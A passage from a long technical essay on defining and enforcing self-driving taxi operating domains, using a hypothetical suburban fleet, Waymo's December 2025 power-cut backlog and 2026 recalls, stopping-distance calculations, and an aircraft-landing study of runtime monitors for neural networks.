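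Regulators can also impose a smaller domain. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on its freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the stoppage followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A company that has specified and tested a mode that excludes freeways can comply with such an order immediately and keep its service running.

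The choice of mode also determines how much spare equipment a car needs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) models a driverless car with 18 components, eleven kinds of fault and six sets of conditions, including night, rain and fog. In this model, the car must retain 70% of its normal ability to perceive its surroundings to continue in a degraded mode after a fault, but only 50% to bring itself to a stop.

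The original car failed the test in six cases, although it had enough sensors overall. The worst case was judging the speed of vehicles ahead in fog after the radar failed. In the model, radar scores 0.90 at this task in fog, lidar 0.33 and a camera 0.18, so the remaining sensors are a poor substitute. The same car passed once the rules let it stop, instead of driving on, after camera, lidar and radar failures. When the rules also let it stop for misaligned and dirty sensors, the number of new failures caused by removing individual sensors fell from 292 to 73.

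Ferreira and Fallahi then looked for savings among the designs that passed. Removing parts saved almost nothing, because the rear camera was the only component the car could lose. Moving functions between parts allowed more options. The best design merged part of the rear lidar's function into the front lidar and cut the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55%. It saved money under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions they tried.

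The paper's inputs were all invented to demonstrate the method, so a manufacturer can learn nothing about a real car from the 5.55% figure. The point about rules is sounder because it depends on the logic, not the particular numbers. But the paper acknowledges that its cost model leaves out towing, interrupted trips and idle vehicles, and the model also omits the traffic stuck behind a stopped car. A company that followed the model literally would tend to spend less on sensors and let its cars stop more often, which would delay other people.

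### Undetected faults and the return to service

None of these responses begins until the system notices the fault. A dead backup computer has no effect on the taxi's driving, so it can stay dead until the main computer fails as well. If a component fails on average once in m hours and a test checks it every T hours, the chance that it is already dead at a random moment is roughly

T / (2m)

as long as T is much smaller than m. Suppose the backup fails once in 10,000 hours. With a self-test before every 12-hour shift, the chance that it is dead when the taxi needs it is about 0.06%. If technicians test it only at an annual service, after some 4,000 hours on the road, the chance is close to one in five. The same hardware gives far less protection, and nothing in the parts list shows the difference.

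The test also has to be able to detect the specific fault. A camera that keeps sending the same frozen picture will pass a check that data are arriving. The bent lidar mount leaves the lidar's electronics working normally, so the taxi could detect the fault by comparing the measured position of a building with its position on the map.

The company also needs to decide carefully when a fault is over. If a loose connector drops out for two seconds and recovers, a check a minute later may find no fault, and the taxi may keep driving until a pothole shakes the connector loose again. The company could allow one such recovery per shift and send the taxi to the depot after the second. A repaired or replaced sensor needs calibrating before the taxi uses it again.

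Limitations raise a similar problem, because conditions can hover around a limit. A taxi that stops whenever rain exceeds 7.6 mm/h and restarts whenever it drops below could spend an hour pulling in and out of traffic. Requiring rain to stay below a lower limit before the taxi restarts, such as 5 mm/h for ten minutes, prevents this, although the taxi will sometimes wait needlessly.

### Failures without a broken part

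Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. It was developed for hardware, whose parts fail at random but at rates engineers can measure, so they can give a lidar motor a meaningful occurrence score. Software failures, by contrast, are systematic. A programming error produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, in every vehicle with that software, until someone changes the design.

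Learned models make this worse, because their designers determine how a model learns but not what it learns. Suppose the taxi's detector works perfectly all day but misses every wheelchair user at dusk. Asking how often it "fails" would then make little sense. Khlaaf adds that FMEA covers defects in individual components and so leaves out failures that arise from their interactions.

The company can accept part of this objection and still use FMEA. The taxi has motors, cables and connectors that wear out, and Khlaaf doesn't dispute that FMEA suits them. The worksheet by Thorn and colleagues also includes failures of algorithms, and it is still useful as a prompt for discussion if the company ignores the occurrence scores in those rows. Ignoring those scores answers the point about rates, but analysing interactions needs another method.

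Khlaaf names two methods, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, engineers name the harms they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of how people and machines control one another, showing the commands they send and the information that comes back. For each command, the engineers ask what happens if it never comes, comes when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, stops too soon or lasts too long. For example, they would ask these questions about the command "proceed", which the operations centre sends to a taxi waiting at a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

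| Problem with "proceed" | What could happen |
| --- | --- |
| It never comes | The taxi blocks the junction |
| It comes while a cyclist is crossing | The taxi drives into the cyclist's path |
| It comes several minutes late | Traffic backs up, and the scene has changed since the operator looked |
| It lasts too long | The taxi applies it to the next junction as well |

All four can happen while every sensor, computer and radio link works as designed, so a part-by-part FMEA might find none of them. Rau and colleagues similarly used STPA to work out how drivers might misuse a system, but analysed the sensors' limits separately.

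STPA gives no probabilities, and it depends on the right diagram. It also doesn't reveal what a detector has learned, so the taxi company still has to test its detector to discover that it misses wheelchair users. Khlaaf concedes that even system-level methods struggle with learned models, because nobody can yet quantify their failures well enough to say how much risk is tolerable.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

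On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the affected junctions with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time they arrived faster than staff could answer them.

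Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission make it possible to reconstruct the day. Waymo (2026) answers the regulator's questions, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's response.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | The first signals fail; by Waymo's account its cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
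| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a working fire; ten minutes later one is still on hold |
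| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stopped automated vehicles |

Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo noted that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and concluded that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in its rulemaking.

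The 96% is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove off counts as having resolved its own stop. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo did not say. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January, Waymo had also refused to say how many vehicles stalled, citing trade secrets. It released the totals three weeks later.

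The city's transport agency, SFMTA, found 42 separate reports of incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its staff keep records to run emergency services and buses, so many incidents probably went unrecorded. The delays caused by the taxis are also hard to separate from those caused by the power cut. Individual cases are clearer. Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles seven times, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved automated vehicles.

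In the terms used here, the cars' occasional uncertainty at dark signals was a limitation, and neither filing describes a broken component in a car that would explain the backlog. Waiting for confirmation is a sensible response for one car at one junction, but it was the weak point here because all the cars relied on the same staff and the power cut made them all request confirmation at once. Fortune reported that Koopman called the incident a failure of operational management, not of software. That is fair about the staffing, but the software was also designed to wait indefinitely.

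A rough model shows how suddenly such a backlog can appear. Suppose forty suburban taxis each send one help request an hour on a normal day, and two operators each take 30 seconds per answer. The operators can answer 240 requests an hour and receive 40. In a power cut, each taxi meets 20 dark signals per hour of driving and requests help at about 40% of them. Including its ordinary request, each taxi sends nine requests per hour of driving, so the fleet would send 360 an hour if none had to wait. The operators can still answer only 240, so each taxi gets an answer every ten minutes. It drives for 6 minutes 40 seconds of that time and waits for 3 minutes 20 seconds, which means about 13 of the forty taxis are stopped at junctions at any moment.

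If the taxis asked about only 10% of the dark signals, they would make 120 requests an hour, half of what the operators can handle, and would wait almost no time for answers. Waits stay short until requests exceed capacity, which may be why Waymo saw no serious trouble for the first few hours.

Stopped cars can also trap one another. Smith noticed in pictures of the scene that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car as a separate case. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its accounts, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, but a longer power cut could easily cause both. In 2022, HORIBA MIRA recommended that any vehicle using wireless data should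 stay safe when it loses the signal.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. Both should shorten the queue. Marking an area also means that cars cross more dark junctions without confirmation, so Waymo needs evidence that the confirmations it has dropped rarely prevented mistakes.

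Neither change would have helped much on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor then asked the state to set standards for automated vehicles during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). SFMTA had already asked in February that companies be required to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to rehearse them with the city.

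The suburban company is more exposed than its size suggests. Its specification excludes streets whose lights have failed and any loss of the mobile link, so a power cut after dark could put all forty taxis outside their ODD within minutes. If each one responds by stopping where it is, the company will have blocked the district with vehicles that are individually in a minimal risk condition. The declaration therefore needs responses for the whole fleet:

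- A taxi that gets no answer within 60 seconds moves to the nearest kerb space it can reach without entering the junction, and alerts the operations centre if there is none.
- The centre stops sending out taxis once ten requests are waiting, and recalls the empty ones in small groups.
- Every taxi keeps enough charge to stand in traffic for two hours and still reach the depot.
- Emergency services have a telephone line that doesn't share staff with the taxis' requests.

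## Working out how the four parts affect one another

The taxi company has a table for the operating environment, a list of events and responses, a state diagram and a set of fault responses. Its engineers wrote these mostly one at a time, so they still have to check that the documents agree. The environment table allows a taxi to drive at 80 km/h in moderate rain by day. The minimum equipment list allows a taxi that has lost some sensors to continue to a stopping place. Neither gives a speed for a taxi that loses a sensor in the rain.

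Koopman and Fratrik require developers to handle every combination of environment, event, behaviour and fault, or declare it outside the domain. Suppose the lists contain 50 environments, 40 events, 20 manoeuvres and 30 fault states, one of which is "no fault". If no part affected another, engineers could check the 140 entries one by one. But Koopman and Fratrik acknowledge that the four parts are coupled, so a choice in one can change what is safe in another. The engineers must therefore account for 50 × 40 × 20 × 30 = 1.2 million combinations.

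Engineers don't have to test every combination. One rule, "no joining the main road with any fault", puts 50 × 40 × 29 = 58,000 combinations outside the domain. Choosing which of the rest to test is a separate problem, which Koopman and Fratrik call an essential next step to manage this complexity without missing combinations that are dangerous even though engineers have dealt with each element individually.

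### How a change spreads

Koopman and Fratrik do not map the dependences between the parts, but many of their list entries contain one.

The environment determines which events can happen, so the company could drop railway signals once it had excluded level crossings. This reasoning works for fixed features such as railway lines, but not for things that move, such as cattle, which can reach a suburban main road if somebody leaves a farm gate open.

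Rain affects how well a vehicle can sense and brake, because it scatters lidar pulses, leaves drops on camera lenses and makes the road slippery. Koopman and Fratrik note that the capabilities of sensors and actuators (the parts that steer and brake) can depend on the conditions the vehicle meets. They also mention load, because an overloaded car or a half-filled tanker handles differently. Their examples of faults caused by the surroundings include ice, salt spray and smashed insects on a sensor.

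Faults, in turn, can restrict the environment in which a vehicle may operate. If a developer wants a vehicle to keep running after a fault, Koopman and Fratrik expect the developer to plan for this, including any limits on the degraded vehicle's operating conditions. The taxi without its forward radar could drive only on residential streets, at up to 30 km/h and when it was not raining.

Fault responses are also manoeuvres. Driving to a lay-by after a fault is the second, shorter mission that Koopman and Fratrik list under manoeuvres. The taxi has to leave its lane, watch for cyclists beside the kerb and check that the lay-by is empty, using only the equipment that still works. If pulling over requires the sensor that has just failed, the company needs a different response.

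These dependencies form a loop. The road and the weather determine how fast the taxi can safely go, its speed determines how far its sensors need to reach, and a sensor fault can make it too slow for the road it is on. The company therefore has to go back to the first of the four lists after writing the last.

### The taxi's top speed in rain and after a fault

With v for the taxi's speed, t for its reaction time and a for its deceleration, the stopping distance behind the company's earlier limits is

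d = vt + v²/(2a)

Setting d equal to the detection distance and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The company based its first limits on a pedestrian in dark clothing and on good tyres. Suppose its engineers add a lorry tyre lying in the lane to the list of objects. The taxi detects it later because it is low and dark. They also allow for part-worn tyres on the taxi, which lengthen the braking distance. The reaction time is still half a second. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a detection distance of 80 metres, the formula gives a maximum speed of √(9 + 960) − 3 = 28.1 m/s. All the decelerations and distances here are assumptions, and the company would have to measure its own.

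| Conditions | Deceleration | Detection distance | Highest safe speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, no fault | 6 m/s² | 80 m | 28.1 m/s (101 km/h) |
| Rain, no fault | 3.5 m/s² | 55 m | 17.9 m/s (65 km/h) |
| Dry, main lidar lost | 6 m/s² | 60 m | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) |
| Rain, main lidar lost | 3.5 m/s² | 35 m | 14.0 m/s (50 km/h) |

The second row contradicts the environment table, which allows 80 km/h in daytime rain. If a taxi travelling at that speed detected the lorry tyre 55 metres away, it would still hit it at 49 km/h. A new entry in the list of objects and a more cautious assumption about the tyres have together made the existing limit unsafe.

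Rain lengthens the taxi's braking distance and shortens its detection distance. The taxi could still do 79 km/h with only the first effect, or 82 km/h with only the second. An engineer who studied either effect alone could report that the taxi more or less keeps up with traffic on the main road. With both effects, it is 15 km/h too slow. The combined loss of speed is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate losses, so the effects do not amplify each other.

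The lidar rows give different speeds for dry roads and rain, so the minimum equipment list's entry for "main lidar lost" needs a weather condition. A taxi that loses its main lidar on a dry road can stay at 80 km/h while it looks for somewhere to stop, but in rain it has to slow to 50 km/h. A single speed for both would be dangerous in rain or needlessly slow in the dry.

It may also need a gradient, because the formula assumes a level road. A 5% downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which lowers the speed limit for fault-free operation in rain from 65 to 60 km/h.

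### Joining the main road and choosing where to stop

On dry roads, the taxi can join the main road and accelerate to the speed of the traffic. In rain, it is limited to 65 km/h, so a car approaching from behind at 80 km/h has to slow down. If that car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes gently at 2 m/s², the car gains 11 metres on the taxi before their speeds match. If the taxi is limited to 50 km/h, the car gains 30 metres. The taxi needs that much space behind it, on top of a normal following distance, before it pulls out. Human drivers also slow down in heavy rain, which narrows the difference in speed, but the company can't count on them to do so in a moderate shower.

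A sensible rule would let taxis join the main road in rain only when there is a longer gap, and never without a working main lidar. If a taxi loses its lidar when it is already on the road, its equipment list allows it three minutes to reach a stopping place. In that time it covers 4 km at its dry-weather speed of 80 km/h, but only 2.5 km at its rain speed of 50 km/h. If the lay-bys are 3 km apart, a taxi that has just passed one can reach the next in time on a dry day but not in the rain.

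The taxi could instead stop in the lane, but the rain that makes the lay-by harder to reach also makes this more dangerous. By the earlier figures for a human driver, someone approaching from behind at 80 km/h needs 69 metres to stop on a dry road and 95 metres on a wet one.

The company can fix this in several ways. It could arrange another stopping place, which changes the environment. It could allow the taxi four minutes instead of three, if the remaining equipment is reliable enough. It could fit a second long-range sensor, or keep taxis off the main road when it rains. An engineer who works only on fault responses might never consider arranging another stopping place or keeping taxis off the main road in the rain.

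Where the taxi stops also determines what it can do next. To leave a lay-by, it has to join the main road from a standstill, which the new rule forbids without the main lidar, so it must wait there until a technician arrives, perhaps with passengers aboard. The nearest lay-by may be a poor choice if it is narrow, has no footpath and is only a few hundred metres before the next one.

### Unlikely combinations in a large fleet

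Rain, a failed lidar and a lorry tyre in the lane are unlikely to occur together, but the specification for a large fleet can't omit the combination for that reason alone.

If a combination occurs once in ten million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once in a thousand years. Waymo's two November 2026 recalls appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. If each car drives 100 miles a day, the fleet covers 3.1 million miles a week and meets the combination about every three weeks. The daily mileage is an assumption, but even at 50 miles a day the interval would only be just over six weeks.

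The suburban company has forty taxis that each drive 200 km a day, so it would meet the same combination about once in five and a half years. It would have an 83% chance of not meeting the combination in its first year, so a first year without it would be poor evidence that the combination can be ignored. If the company grew to 4,000 taxis, it would meet the combination about once every 20 days.

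A company that tries to show that a combination is improbable can easily go wrong by multiplying separate frequencies as though the parts were independent. Suppose a taxi's main lidar fails once in 5,000 hours of driving, and it rains for 5% of those hours. Multiplying gives one failure in rain per 100,000 hours, so forty taxis on the road for ten hours a day would have one every 250 days. But if half of all lidar failures happen in rain because water gets into a connector, the fleet will have one every 25 days. Failures in rain are then ten times as common as the company estimated, and it can't see this in its overall failure rate.

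### Waymo's recalls over floods and closed lanes

Three Waymo recalls in 2026 show these dependencies in a real fleet. In each, the cars did not detect or respond to something well enough, and Waymo initially dealt with this by changing where they could drive.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that it might not be able to cross on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, but slowed down and carried on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Koopman and Fratrik had already listed floods as temporary obstacles in 2019. The defect involves a combination of road speed, water and the car's response, since it concerns cars that slow but do not stop for possible deep water on "higher speed roadways". Slowing down does little to help if the car can't cross the water. The filing gives no cause. The software may have balanced the risk from the water against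 the risk of stopping on a fast road, but that is speculation.

On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further conditions in which its cars might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It applied these restrictions to all 3,791 affected systems, narrowing the operating environment to compensate for a gap in event response. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report once it could describe that remedy.

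The second recall covered 3,871 systems and concerned driving in freeway construction zones. Waymo first filed it on 17 June, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which a passenger wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

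The Bay Area entries show how a response to one event can take a car into a different environment. Moving over to avoid a hazard may be the right response on an open freeway. But if the lane the car moves into is closed, the car is then travelling at freeway speed among people on foot and slow machinery, which are rare on the open freeway.

The thirteen entries fell on just three days, which an average rate per mile would not show. Waymo's cars run the same software and many use the same roads, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. A combination may come up only once a month but involve seven cars when it does.

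Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and started installing new software on 16 June. As NHTSA's amended report of 2 July describes it, the remedy touched all four parts of the domain:

- **Operating environment:** operational changes to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them.
- **Events:** better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them than for other freeway hazards, and a better response to emergency vehicles there.
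- **System behaviour:** a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.
- **Fault management:** more help from remote assistants for a car that has already entered one.

All driverless cars had the software by 29 June. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but the return was evidently gradual, since on 30 July Barmann still expected cars to return to Bay Area freeways "in the coming days". *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described a similar restart on 29 July.

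The problem came back in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers reports three more incidents on 9 November. Claims Journal reported that none of these incidents involved injuries or collisions.

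California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that seemed to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. It also noted that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the closure incident to 5 November, which would put it before the update. KQED, writing on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the three entries of 9 November better and would mean the update failed within three days.

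Waymo filed the closed-lane recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November, the same day as the one over hand signals. Waymo is still working on a permanent remedy and is keeping its cars off freeways until it has one.

The first recall lists 13 entries in 38 days, and the second lists 11 incidents in 40 days. These counts show that the June remedy left a substantial part of the problem unsolved. They aren't enough to tell whether the June software helped, because the filings don't give the number of freeway miles driven and the first list leaves out some "other events" that Waymo considered.

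### What a restriction costs

Restricting the cars was the right first step in all three cases, mainly because it was fast. Waymo kept its cars away from likely floods within a day, whereas the construction-zone software took four weeks to begin reaching the cars. A restriction also doesn't depend on better detection, and a regulator can easily check whether a car has driven on a forbidden road.

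The better a company can predict a danger, the more narrowly it can restrict its service. Rain forecasts and maps of low-lying roads give some warning of floods, so Waymo could leave most of its service unrestricted. Lane closures are harder to predict because, although some are scheduled, a road crew can also put out cones with little notice. On 6 November, Waymo tried to reduce its cars' exposure without leaving the freeways, but the cars entered closed lanes three more times. After that, a blanket restriction was the only reliable option left.

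Blanket restrictions, however, slow trips for no gain in safety when they keep cars off freeways that have no cones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California order applies to one state, but Waymo paused freeway trips in all five areas. This was California's second halt that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

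Some of those trips may even have become more dangerous. Suppose the suburban company bans its taxis from the main road in rain, and a 4 km trip turns into 6 km on residential streets, past the school. If the risk per kilometre is r₁ on the main road and r₂ on the streets, the ban reduces the risk of the trip only if

4r₁ > 6r₂

Banning the taxis from the main road in the rain reduces risk only if that road is more than one and a half times as dangerous per kilometre as the side streets. It may well be at 80 km/h, but it may not be at 65 km/h, in which case a lower speed limit is better than a ban. The ban would also send all the taxis on to the same side streets when a shower starts, and the San Francisco power cut showed that a whole fleet reacting in the same way at once can cause problems.

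Passengers may also give up on the taxi and drive themselves. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If this held for freeway trips, a long ban could cause more crashes than it prevented. But the figure is an average, and we can learn little from it about how the cars behave among road workers, whose presence the DMV stressed. Those workers don't benefit from a passenger's safer journey, and a good average is a weak reason to accept a specific, known danger to them.

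Restrictions also make it harder to gather the evidence for lifting them. The California order stays in force until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, and KQED reports that it covers testing as well as normal operation. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also restricted its freeway driving elsewhere to "evaluate our performance". Without driverless trips on freeways, the evidence has to come from simulation, closed courses or cars with people at the wheel. There is still a strong case for demanding it, because Waymo restricted its cars in May, changed the software in June and gradually returned to the freeways, but from October its cars were again driving into closed lanes.

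### Whether the parts could be independent

The taxi example shows why the independent axes that Koopman and Fratrik would like are hard to find. Suppose the company wants to know whether a taxi may drive at 60 km/h.

| | Main lidar working | Main lidar lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | Safe | Safe |
| Rain | Safe | Unsafe |

Separate lists of acceptable weather and acceptable faults aren't enough, because weather and faults aren't independent. The taxi copes with rain when its lidar works, and with a lost lidar when the road is dry, so each condition would go on its list. Together, the lists would then permit driving in rain without lidar, which is unsafe. The company could remove either rain or the lost lidar, but that would also rule out a safe combination. Renaming the categories wouldn't help, since the dependence comes from how rain affects sensors and tyres.

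The four parts could be separated more cleanly. Koopman and Fratrik list the freshness of maps under the environment and stale map data under faults. They also list keep-out zones under the environment and temporary keep-out zones among the obstacles. Putting each of these in a single place would keep engineers from counting it twice or each assuming that somebody else had dealt with it.

Engineers can also describe a combination by its physical effects instead of its causes. Fog, dusk, mud and a failed lidar shorten the detection distance. Ice, worn tyres and a downhill slope reduce the deceleration. With those two numbers, the stopping formula gives a safe speed for any mixture of causes, even one that nobody has listed. This single calculation replaces a very large table, although the two numbers are not independent, because rain changes both.

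This only works for dangers that the taxi can avoid by stopping in time. A longer detection distance would not have helped a Waymo car that detected the cones but gave them too low a priority, and braking distance doesn't determine whether a taxi should obey a stranger who waves it through a red light. This also makes the limit harder to check. A dispatcher at the depot can see that it is raining but not that a taxi's detection distance has dropped to 35 metres, so the taxi would have to estimate that distance as it drives.

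## Detecting during operation that a limit has been reached

The federal test framework that introduced the four parts lists dangerous failures for each of the three systems it covers (the traffic jam system, the highway system and the ride-hailing vehicle). All three lists include failing to identify the ODD boundary, which leaves the vehicle operating beyond its capabilities.

A limit may have no effect if the system can't detect that it has been reached. If the taxi may not drive in more than 7.6 mm/h of rain but can't distinguish 5 mm/h from 12 mm/h, it will keep driving in 12 mm/h of rain, and no fault response will begin.

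Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, regard ODD exits as inevitable on open roads. Their example is a self-driving lorry that travels between logistics centres and may not operate in heavy snowfall. The developer must show that the lorry measures the snowfall correctly, that it recognises from this measurement when it has left its ODD, and that this recognition triggers the manoeuvre to a safe stop. Their general template had only the first two claims, and they added the third for this example. The third claim is easy to overlook, and the Waymo car that detected water on a flooded road but kept driving failed at about that point.

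### Checking each limit

The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a declared limit. For each row of the environment table, the taxi company needs a data source and has to know how its data can be misleading.

| Limit | How the taxi could check it | How the check can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveyed streets only | Satellite position compared with the map | Buildings reflect the signal, so the taxi appears to be one street away |
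| Rain up to 7.6 mm/h | District gauges and a sensor on the windscreen | A shower falls between gauges, and the windscreen collects more drops at higher speed |
| At least 5 lux | Light sensor on the roof | The taxi is under a street lamp, but the road ahead is dark |
| No ice | Air temperature, and wheel slip during gentle test braking | The road is dry, but the next bridge is icy |
| Roadworks data under 24 hours old | Time stamp on the data | The data are fresh, but the road crew never reported its work |
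| No streets with unreported roadworks | None until the cones come into view | The taxi is already in the street |

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) suggests the test braking and adds that engineers still have to work out how much self-testing is worthwhile.

The taxi can't observe the last limit in the table in time to stay within it, so that limit is useless as written. The company should move unreported roadworks to its list of events and have the taxi slow down at the first cone.

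The taxi must also monitor itself, because the declaration covers faults as well as surroundings. While the taxi drives, its software can check that each sensor's data arrive on time, keep changing, and agree with another sensor's data.

Once the service is running, the company can measure how well its checks work. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the lorry fails to detect snowfall, and how often the manoeuvres it starts end in a safe stop. Measuring the first requires an independent record of the weather, because the lorry's own logs won't show snow it failed to detect.

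### Permitted scenes and familiar scenes

These checks don't show whether the taxi's detector was trained on scenes like the one in front of it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring compares each input with the training data and flags inputs that differ markedly. An input can differ in appearance, as when fog washes out an image, or in content, as when an unfamiliar kind of object appears. Appearance is easier to check because software can compare simple properties such as brightness, while checking content requires a method that can interpret the image.

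A permitted scene may still be unfamiliar, and a familiar one may be forbidden.

| | Resembles the training data | Differs from the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the declared environment | Dry afternoon on the main road | Police road check |
| Outside the declared environment | Shower of 12 mm/h | Hail |

The company permits police road checks, but they are so rare that its training data may not include one. A monitor that checked only the declared limits would accept a road check even if the system had never been trained on one. Showers of 12 mm/h may be common in the data because the company recorded them during development, before its engineers worked out the stopping distances. A monitor that checked only whether conditions were familiar would then accept these showers, even though they are outside the declared limits.

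The detector can also make mistakes in a scene that is permitted and familiar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore add a third kind of monitoring, called out-of-model-scope (OMS). An OMS monitor checks the network's internal values or its output for signs of error, such as low confidence or an object that vanishes for a single frame. They argue that many published "OOD" detectors belong in this group, because an odd internal value may come from a strange input or from the network misreading an ordinary one.

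### Three monitors in an aircraft landing experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The declared conditions require the aircraft to be inside a cone-shaped approach region, 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 km) from the runway, with limits on its angles. They also require clear daylight and a fully visible runway.

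In a public dataset, 64% of the 12,212 training images came from inside the cone. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest, trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used five other runways for validation. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, including some images taken from outside the cone.

The monitors worked in sequence. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the cone. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the image is) and number of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training set. The OMS monitor used boxes enclosing the network's internal values from correct detections in training, and rejected any new detection whose values fell outside them.

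An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or marked a region that did not closely match the runway. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images by this strict standard. Dario and colleagues report three shares of all images: wrong ones that a monitor rejected (safety gain), wrong ones that it accepted (residual hazard), and correct ones that it rejected (availability cost). The table converts these shares into detection and false alarm rates.

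| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. However, the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors (last column), even though together they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors, and the ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than that. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out images the network got wrong.

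The comparison is a little unfair because the ODD monitor is meant to detect when the aircraft leaves its declared conditions, not to predict the network's errors. An aircraft outside the cone has left those conditions even if the network still finds the runway, so many of the monitor's "false alarms" were correct.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels. They left out the ODD monitor because the aircraft's recorded position did not change. The declared conditions exclude fog, but the dataset has no weather information, so the monitor could not enforce that limit.

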